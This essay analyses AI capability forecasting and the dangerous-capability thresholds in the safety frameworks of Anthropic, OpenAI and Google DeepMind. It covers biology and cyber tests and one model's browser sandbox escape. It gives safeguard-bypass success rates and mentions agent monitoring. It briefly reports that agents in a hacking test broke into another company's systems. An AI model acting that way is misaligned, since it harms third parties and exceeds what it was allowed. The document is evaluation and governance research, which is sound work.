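For example, if *a* is 1, a model with an ability of 1 gets 95% of questions right at difficulty −2, 73% at difficulty 0 and 5% at difficulty 4. A model with an ability of 2 gets 98%, 88% and 12%. The gains are 3, 15 and 7 percentage points, although ability rises by 1 each time. Researchers can also use the formula to compare models that took different tests, as long as other models link those tests.

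The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's main index, covers a much wider set of benchmarks. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with IQ, the units depend partly on the formula, so a rise from 150 to 160 may not be as large an improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. The index also reflects the biases of its benchmarks. Developers train models for many of these benchmarks, and few of them have much to do with dangerous capabilities.

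### Drawing a forecast band

A forecast band shows where the next model's score should fall if the trend continues. The usual method is to fit a straight line to past record scores, extend it to the new model's release date and add a margin on both sides:

margin = *k* × *s* × √(1 + 1 ÷ *n* + *d*² ÷ *D*)

Here *s* is how far past scores typically lie from the line and *n* is the number of past scores. *d* is the time between the new release and the average past release, and *D* is the sum of the squared distances of the past releases from that average. The last term widens the band as the forecast reaches further ahead. *k* depends on how often the band should contain the result and is 1.81 for a 90% band based on 12 scores.

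This can be tried on Epoch AI's table of scores, which lists 12 successive records by reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. A line fitted to these records rises 14 points a year, and the scores typically fall within about 1.2 points of it. Extending the line to 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came out, gives a predicted score of 161.8, with a 90% band from 159.3 to 164.3. Fable 5 scored 162.5, almost exactly on trend. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities with its hardest software tasks, but also judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance.

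The band is a weak test for jumps. Its upper edge is 2.5 points above the line, so a model could have made two months of extra progress and still fall inside it. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than the band. A score just outside the band therefore justifies more tests but doesn't prove a jump.

Large jumps stand out from steady progress. In December 2024, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash set a record of 135.2 for models without the new reasoning training, and six days later OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7. Models without that training had been improving by about six points a year, so at that rate they would have taken about 15 months to reach o1's score.

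### How many times progress sped up

Everyone agrees that o1 was a large step, but they disagree about whether progress then settled into a faster, steady pace or has kept accelerating. The answer affects how to draw the next band.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. The curves range from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date. To compare them, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more model and repeated this. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, a pair of straight lines described progress best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep accelerating also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine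 a growth rate.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, which developers have not focused on in training. Epoch had only about a year of earlier results for it, so Epoch could have missed a change. Still, the three measures that sped up all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The same kind of training would raise scores on all three, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

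Researchers can't date the change precisely either. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon that October. The earlier date is five months before the first reasoning models, so something else may have contributed, but the data are too rough to show it. Epoch's interval for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, spans 6.5 points, or about 13 months of progress at the old rate. Both dates come well before AI could do much of a laboratory's research, so AI doing that research is an unlikely explanation for the 2024 change.

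In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that each of two labs had sped up only once. If they did so at different times, a graph of the best model from any lab could appear to show continual acceleration.

Epoch's scores for OpenAI and Anthropic loosely fit this idea. OpenAI's models gained about two points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 14 a year from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's gained 12 to 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, then 21 a year up to Fable 5. Choosing other models as the end points changes these rates considerably. Every score also has an uncertainty interval of several points, so Anthropic's scores would look much the same if its progress had accelerated gradually.

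Even if the argument isn't settled, a testing team can draw a separate band for each developer, plan with the fastest recent rate, and recalculate when a model's result falls outside its developer's band.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether AI models gain some abilities suddenly. On many tests, scores stay close to zero for small models and then jump for larger ones. Sceptics reply that the scoring method often creates this effect. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, models can improve for years without their scores changing.

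The effect can be strong. Suppose a model attempts a task with 32 steps, has the same chance of completing each one, and stops at its first failure.

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 80% to 90% more than doubles the number of steps it completes, but someone who counts only complete successes would hardly notice. To them, the later rise from 95% to 98% looks like a breakthrough.

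This explains many apparent jumps, but not all of them. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, examined how small language models learn to continue a sequence they have already seen once. The study measured the model's advantage at predicting repeated text. In one family of public models, this rose from 0.02 after about one billion tokens of training to 9.7 after about two billion. Partial credit would not have smoothed that curve, because the measure was already continuous.

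Gradual improvement can also have sudden consequences. An attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps needed to steal the data may get nothing. A library should therefore record both partial credit, which gives an earlier warning, and complete successes, which show whether a model already has the dangerous capability.

### The first complete break-in

The best recent example of a result that could surprise evaluators comes from The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step practice network. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete every step in at least one of its ten attempts.

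Anyone who had tracked only complete break-ins had reason to be surprised, because no earlier model had finished. The number of steps completed had given some warning, since the best earlier run, by Claude Opus 4.6, had completed 22 of the 32. Chance also affects which model finishes first, since a model with a 10% chance of completing the network on each attempt would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

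Hacking tests that measure one skill at a time were less helpful because, according to Point Estimate, their results were consistent with both a model exactly on trend and one several months ahead. These tests also leave out the hardest part of a real attack, which is linking dozens of steps across several machines.

Longer trends had correctly shown that models were getting better at hacking, but had underestimated how fast. By mid-2025, UK AISI had seen the length of hacking tasks that models could complete grow from under ten minutes to over an hour in about two years, and that year a model passed one of its expert-level tasks for the first time. In February 2026, according to a passage quoted by Pulse Augur, evaluators put the doubling time for hacking at 4.7 months, around half their estimate from the previous November. Over the five months to April, the older estimate implied growth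 by a factor of about 1.4, and the newer one by a factor of about 2.1.

That revision is the best-documented surprise in the case. Evaluators had some reason to expect a complete break-in before long if they counted steps and used the February estimate, but not if they counted only complete break-ins and relied on the autumn estimate.

### Can anyone see a jump coming?

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used past data to test six ways of forecasting steady progress. Some predict a test score directly from a model's release date or computing power. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a combined index, and then convert it into a test score.

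The second approach is useful for a team whose own tests are not ready. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used a combined index to predict Mythos Preview's time horizon before METR had measured it. Across 14 earlier reasoning models, the index accounted for nearly 98% of the variation in time horizons, and it gave a forecast of 16 hours for Mythos Preview. METR's tasks turned out to be unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody could properly check the forecast. Even an index that closely fits past models could fail on a model trained with a new method. For example, nobody could have used models from before o1 to predict how much reasoning training would add.

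Howe's paper comes closer to forecasting a jump itself. The ability to continue a repeated sequence depends on a small circuit inside the model, and a component that looks back at the previous word or symbol has to form first. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting points and watched for that component. It appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, and the models gained the ability in almost exactly the same order as they formed the component. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

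To check for false alarms, Howe trained 15 models that could never gain the ability, ten because their data contained no repetition and five because they had too few layers. The warning never went off. The fixed rule then passed two blind tests of whether it could predict when models would gain the ability. Its predictions were within the stated range for all ten models with a different design and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language.

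Then Howe built a language in which the early component was useful for another purpose. The component formed in all ten models that could never gain the ability, so each set off a false alarm. Requiring early signs in the model's behaviour as well as the component removed the false alarms. Precursor tasks carry the same risk, since a model may learn the easier skill for reasons unrelated to the dangerous one. A team can check for this by running its precursor tasks on older models that everybody agrees are harmless.

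Howe's result applies to small models and to one ability whose mechanism researchers already understood. No one knows which components would have to form before a model can run a long cyberattack. The warning also came late, about 84% of the way to the ability's arrival. If an ability appeared on day 90 of a training run, a warning at that point would come around day 76. That leaves two weeks, which is enough time to pause the run but not to build new safeguards.

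In the first 30 models, behaviour improved slightly before the jump, but the improvement gave almost no indication of when the jump would come. This is a problem for people who rely on partial credit. Partial credit works well when a task consists of many steps that a model masters one by one, but it may work badly when success depends on a single missing skill.

### Pretraining loss as another measure

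All of these methods need a model that can attempt tasks. Pretraining loss is available earlier. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The loss is its average prediction error on text it has not seen:

loss = −average of log(*p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^loss, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, and a loss of 0.76 to about 2.1.

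OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this as a shared measure for AI developers. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the company's own figures, measured mostly on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

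Loss avoids several problems with running task libraries. It needs no harness or human grader, and refusals don't affect it. It also changes smoothly, so it shows gradual progress that an all-or-nothing score can hide. Developers can also predict it before they train a model.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. A cap on pretraining would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

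The figures support the first objection. They pair OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's own capability index, as reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An alarm based on loss would not have gone off during the largest jump of recent years. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index. Loss has fallen quickly again since GPT-5.3, so such an alarm might still detect the next jump.

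In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models with public weights to estimate how much a cap on loss would slow progress. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts anyone can assume the same holds for the leading companies, but if it does, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

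Comparing companies' losses is hard because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one model splits 100 characters into 25 tokens with a loss of 0.8 each, and another splits them into 40 tokens with a loss of 0.5 each. Both have a total loss of 20 and predict the text equally well, but the second looks much better per token. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens solves this, but not the larger problem that each company measures loss on its own private code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) adds that OpenAI's proposal names no outside body to check the numbers.

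In a warning system, loss is most useful for scheduling tests. If it falls faster than expected during training, the team should bring forward the full test and have harder tasks ready. Loss can't replace the tasks, because nobody knows which abilities appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them today. A team that hears of a model approaching that range should add new kinds of task as well as longer ones.

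## Do companies' safety frameworks meet the requirements?

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind address real dangers, and in August 2026 test results led OpenAI to tighten its controls on an unreleased model. But all three frameworks mostly lack a test result, fixed in advance, that would oblige the company to act.

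### The thresholds and what they trigger

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds to classify models in September 2026. All three companies have thresholds for AI that does AI research.

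| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower: significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Higher: replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones | No threshold |
| OpenAI | High: give beginners meaningful help with known threats. Critical: help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without people | High: significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Critical: find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without people, or run new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
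| Google DeepMind | Tracked: help that creates a real risk of significant harm. Critical: help that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Critical: enough help with major attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale |

When a model reaches a threshold, the company usually has to add safeguards rather than stop. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at its High level, and also during development at its Critical level.

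Crossing Anthropic's higher threshold would change less than the threshold's wording suggests. Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and would advise policymakers on the most likely threats. The policy also recommends tougher measures for the whole industry, including security that even well-resourced attackers would struggle to defeat, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

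Google DeepMind can release a model that has reached a critical level if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Among other things, it considers whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, since another release would then add little danger. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, but if every company follows it, the first careless one lowers the standard for the rest. Anthropic allows itself a similar argument, but if the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

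### Anthropic's biology tests

Anthropic already treats its strongest models as past the lower threshold, so only the higher threshold still needs an early warning. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but that it fell short of the higher threshold.

A model reaches the higher threshold if it lets a well-funded team, with recent PhDs from top universities, do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The resulting weapon must be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic revised this definition in May 2026. The equivalent threshold in 2025 was about substantially helping "moderately resourced state programs", so nobody can directly compare how far models were from the threshold in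 2025 and 2026.

Quick tests no longer help much as early warnings, because models already pass them. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports that the model scored 57.4% on a virology test, compared with 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and an expert baseline of 22.1%. On two longer virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.94, both above the benchmark of 0.80. Later models will presumably pass these tests too.

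Tests with people had more room to show improvement. In a virology trial that April, participants working with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and nobody produced a complete protocol. The average was 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Since participants did better with Opus 4.5 than with the newer Opus 4.6, the drop to 4.3 could also be partly chance.

For the higher threshold, the most informative published test is an exercise in which people use the model to plan a difficult project. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the latest results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The exercise had two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Participants had 16 hours, and 13 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare earths scenario said they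 couldn't have finished in that time without the model.

Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team of phage specialists wrote the highest-rated one. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers only loosely connected to the problem, overestimated how new small variations on existing work were, and misjudged which technical details mattered.

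These weaknesses reasonably justify classifying the model as below the threshold, because judgement is much of what a rare specialist contributes. Models also have far more room to improve on the exercise than on the written tests. But the exercise still has three problems as a warning system.

The time estimates depend heavily on the scenario. For the crop-disease exercise with the older Mythos 5, the graders' estimate was 40 to 95 working days, so comparing only the headline figures would suggest that Anthropic's models had become much less useful by November. The rise from 8.4 to 15 days is informative only if Anthropic gave both models the same tasks and had the same people grade them.

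Mowshowitz also quotes no results from specialists working without the model. The threshold is about replacing specialists, so the most direct test would compare non-specialists who have the model with specialists who don't. The participants believed they needed the model, but this is weak evidence, since people are poor judges of what they would have managed without it.

The tools, and not the model, may have caused some of the failures. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic linked to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model's ability. A well-funded attacker would fix such problems before starting. Anthropic should fix them too and repeat part of the exercise. Otherwise, a better interface could raise the scores with no change to the model.

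At least one of Anthropic's automated tests also has an elicitation problem. In a task about designing RNA sequences, people were told to spend no more than two to three hours, while Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use and one million tokens, which would cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's prices. METR's 2024 guidance was to spend at least twice the cost of human labour. If specialists earn $150 to $250 an hour, that would have meant a minimum budget of $600 to $1,500. A larger budget might not have changed the score, but Anthropic could check cheaply by plotting the score against the budget.

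### OpenAI's biology tests

OpenAI's models have also reached its lower threshold for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes all three models in that family as High, so the open question for later models is whether they are Critical. A model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or do the engineering itself. Turner quotes several tests from GPT-6.2's system card that are relevant to these two abilities.

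For the second route, the company Sequitur Research built a simulated laboratory. GPT-6.2 Astra had to change the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on its own results, work that would take weeks in a real laboratory. It had to design the experiments, operate instruments and recover from mistakes without human guidance once a run had started. This task resembles the dangerous act much more closely than a written exam does, although a simulation includes only the difficulties its makers thought of.

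OpenAI adds that it does not yet have "an indicative threshold" for a concerning result on this test. That is forgivable the first time a test is run, because a sensible threshold needs a baseline. The baseline now exists, so OpenAI should set the threshold before it tests the next model.

EUREKA-Bench covers an earlier step on the first route. The model has to invent methods for predicting properties such as protein stability or which bacteria a phage will infect. The test measures each method's accuracy on hidden results and grades its novelty separately. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee. EUREKA-Bench is therefore a precursor task, as is Bio-Probe, the small test built from unpublished experiments.

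In the most direct test of the first route, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get sensitive information about known and new threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They concluded that the model "shows weakness" at thinking up biological threats and struggles to combine known ideas into creative ones.

This is reassuring about beginners, but it is much weaker evidence about the Critical threshold. OpenAI told the experts to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. The threshold is about a model helping an expert, who would ask precise questions, reject bad answers and supply missing ideas. A better test would let the same two experts use everything they know. OpenAI sensibly did not publish the details, because they might draw attention to harmful ideas, but this means outsiders know little more than OpenAI's conclusion.

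### Cyber: from ruling out to relying on safeguards

OpenAI has passed its highest threshold in cybersecurity. It released GPT-5.6, which it rated High, on 9 July 2026. On 7 August, after a few days of tests on the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent.

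By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra had a perfect score on the hacking test ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a newer version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During the newer test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

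Experts then had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built a complete attack that broke out of the browser's protected area and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. These trials come close to Karnofsky's limit evaluation, since the model did much of the dangerous act itself, on real software.

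OpenAI handled the uncertainty well by acting when it could no longer rule the capability out, instead of waiting for proof. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. Not all of the slowdown was a response to the threshold. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after agents taking a hacking test broke into another company's systems.

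However, the August announcement gave only 25 days' warning before the conclusion that Astra was Critical, and the model was on sale two days after that, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). An alert level between High and Critical, with its own preset result, might have started the work during GPT-5.6's development.

The case for releasing Astra now depends on its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass them, the model refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds filters outside the model, monitors riskier accounts and limits who can use the most advanced hacking abilities.

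Anthropic has reached a similar position without declaring that a model crossed a cyber threshold, because its current policy has none. It says strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology allow it to offer Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone. Organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Google DeepMind's framework still depends on whether a model has reached its one cyber level. Even for a model that has, the company recommends only moderately strong protection for the weights, because it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage if someone steals them.

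A library of hacking tasks remains useful after a company stops trying to show that its models lack the capability. The tasks can show how strong the safeguards need to be. They can also show when models with public weights, whose safeguards anyone can remove, reach the level of capability at which a company restricted its own model.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Of the three companies, Google DeepMind has the design closest to the one in the earlier sections. It runs "early warning evaluations", which test specific threat scenarios to see how close a model is to a critical level. For each critical level, it also defines an alert threshold with a safety buffer, meant to trigger if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment.

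When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines how close the model is to the critical level, consulting internal and external experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. The plan will usually include stronger security and safeguards.

Google DeepMind's framework gives no score for any alert threshold. A threshold may draw on test results, experts' opinions and other information, so an outsider can't tell whether a given model has reached one. The company could fix this without revealing any tasks by publishing a digital fingerprint of each threshold before testing and the threshold itself afterwards.

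Google DeepMind must do a full assessment before it first releases a new model to outsiders. For later versions, it checks the model's general test scores and other characteristics after further training. It repeats the full assessment only if the model is meaningfully more capable and the company believes this could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It may also test more often if "the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate".

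That last rule works only if somebody notices the faster progress in time. Suppose the buffer covers six months of normal progress, and a new model brings eight months' worth at once, which is within one estimate's range for Claude Mythos Preview. The model could go from below the alert threshold to above the critical level between two tests, and its test results would be the first sign that progress had sped up. The company should test more often by default, for example after every large training run, and could relax this once several models in a row had followed the trend. The lighter checks after training help, but general test scores might not show an improvement limited to one dangerous skill.

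One of Google DeepMind's critical levels can't give an early warning as written. A model reaches the company's first level for AI research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress substantially faster than in the past. By then the acceleration has already happened, so any early warning has to come from the alert threshold below that level.

### The three companies against the six requirements

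The verdicts below concern biology and cyber. For Google DeepMind they rest on the framework alone, which names no individual tests.

| Requirement | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger, genuine failures | Partly met: the expert exercise is close to the threat, but faulty tools may explain some failures | Partly met: the tests follow the threat closely, but the expert trial imitated a beginner | Partly met: the levels start from threat scenarios, but there is no rule for checking why a model failed |
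| Headroom | Partly met: plenty in the expert exercise, almost none in the quick virology tests | Partly met: some left in biology, but models have passed the top cyber threshold | Unclear without knowing the tests |
| Strong elicitation | Partly met: models with few refusals, but a small budget in at least one test | Met in cyber, where the model attacked real software; weaker in biology | Met on paper: tools and computing budget are meant to match each threat |
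| Alarm set in advance | Not met: no preset results | Partly met: being unable to rule out Critical led to action, but a new biology test has no threshold | Partly met: alert thresholds exist, but the framework gives no values |
| Protection from contamination | Partly met: reports written by people are hard to leak, but the policy has no rule on it | Largely met: new flaws replaced a suspect test, and some biology tasks use unpublished results | Unclear: no rule in the framework |
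| Early results | Partly met: regular risk reports, but a gap for models in internal use | Partly met: testing during development, but 27 days from the first warning to release | Partly met: the full assessment is due only before outside release |

Anthropic's record shows that a written requirement doesn't guarantee good testing. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as giving the model many attempts or letting it reason before answering. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer it had promised. It judged the added risk minimal. It deserves some credit for disclosing the failures, because outsiders could hardly have found them.

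It then relaxed the rules by lengthening the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, because testing every three months had left teams too little time to improve their methods. The reason is fair, but the drawback is that models can improve much more between tests. If their time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six.

Anthropic's current policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis whenever the company publicly releases a significantly more capable model. For models used only inside the company, the policy sets a 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of misalignment and automated research, but not of biology. A model that Anthropic kept for its own staff could therefore be well past the higher biology threshold for months before a published analysis was due. Safeguards on the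 public product would not help if someone stole that model.

### Meta, xAI and the others

*Common Elements* compares the frameworks of all twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven addressed how to draw out a model's full capability during testing.

Meta defines its biology threats by what people could do with a model's help. One of its scenarios is a small group with low or moderate skills consistently carrying out complex laboratory procedures. This is close to what Hong and colleagues measured in their trial with beginners, so Meta's threshold has an unusually clear link to a possible test. But the thresholds concern what AI would "uniquely enable". If that means help that no rival model offers, a model might never count as dangerous once a rival offers the same help.

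xAI relied more than most on numerical thresholds, as did Magic, a smaller developer of coding models. Numbers are easier to check than opinions. But neither company was among the seven that addressed elicitation, and a precise pass mark offers little protection if nobody has tried hard to make the model pass. xAI also described its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", which commits it to very little.

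Microsoft uses written descriptions to rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. In biology, helping someone with a PhD develop a known threat is medium risk, while meaningfully helping them develop and deliver a new one is high risk. Amazon applies its safeguards when tests "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. This puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because a weak test will rarely demonstrate that a model has crossed a threshold even when it has. OpenAI's response to Astra is much safer because it began when the company could no longer rule out the danger.

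### Judgement or a preset number

The developers' best defence is that no single score can capture such a complicated danger. When Anthropic stopped using preset tests in 2024, it argued that they could miss new risks or give warnings too early. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each in advance. The company now has to weigh all the evidence and argue for its conclusion. Google DeepMind likewise expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis", and Microsoft values the flexibility of written descriptions.

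If Anthropic had tied its higher threshold to beating experts on the virology exam, Claude Opus 4.6 would already have crossed it. Yet the weaknesses in the November exercise give good reason to think that even Mythos 5.2 can't replace a leading specialist. Expert trials also showed Astra's abilities far more clearly than ExploitBench did.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below Anthropic's biology threshold and thinks most such decisions have been good, but he wants to know what higher score would have triggered the threshold. He worries that scores rise a little with each model and each small rise looks acceptable, until one day a model overcomes the remaining weaknesses. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

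He is right to ask, and Anthropic could answer him without giving up judgement. Before the next exercise, it could announce that if any team without specialists scores 5 or more out of 10 for feasibility, an outside group will review the evidence within two weeks. Experts would still decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. The cutoff would only prevent the company from dismissing a striking result on its own, and setting it too low would at worst lead to an unnecessary review.

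Ajeya Cotra goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that companies' claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, so it is premature to have auditors check them. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can judge the conclusions. Rival companies would also learn from it, since published work is the main way they find out about each other's safety methods.

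Cotra writes about the risk that people lose control of AI, where publishing evidence rarely helps an attacker. In biology, publishing evidence can sometimes help one, as OpenAI said of its expert trial. Much of her argument still applies, because a company can publish its pass marks, the number of experts, the budgets and the range of the graders' scores without describing any dangerous ideas. Outside experts can examine the rest confidentially.

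Current rules don't guarantee an external review. Anthropic's policy requires a full one only when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Crossing the higher biology threshold would not be enough, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time. Anthropic let outsiders test an early version of Mythos 5.1 for other risks but disclosed no outside assessment of its biological abilities.

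### What governments require

Two sets of public rules now apply to these thresholds, and *Common Elements* quotes both. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The quoted passage lets each company choose its own thresholds. This gives companies an incentive to keep them vague, because a promise to weigh all the evidence is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to act at three passes out of 40.

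The code of practice under the EU's AI Act is more demanding. For each major risk, companies that sign the code must define measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. Few companies' thresholds comfortably meet these requirements. For example, it is hard to measure whether a model can stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

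The rule about an unreached level also raises a problem for OpenAI. Astra has reached Critical, the highest cyber level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the company needs to add a higher one. That level might appear in another document, such as the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. A new level would be useful for more than compliance, because OpenAI currently has no defined point at which a model more dangerous than Astra would trigger another warning.

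## One threshold followed through 2026: automated AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusually well documented in public. During 2026 Anthropic published two risk reports that covered it, METR reviewed both, and Anthropic had to describe the threshold to investors before selling shares. These documents show how Anthropic decided whether a model had crossed the threshold after the company's tests had stopped being informative.

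### From tasks to a survey of 16 staff

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 and split it into two levels the following March. A model reached the lower level if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Once a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

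A researcher's projects last for months, so a model that fails at a day's work can't replace a researcher. In 2024 Anthropic was measuring autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Such tasks can rule out that a model could replace a researcher only while models fail them. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so it would probably pass more than half of even the eight-hour tasks.

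According to a thread that wunan quoted on LessWrong, Anthropic's AI research tests were already all close to saturation with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff.

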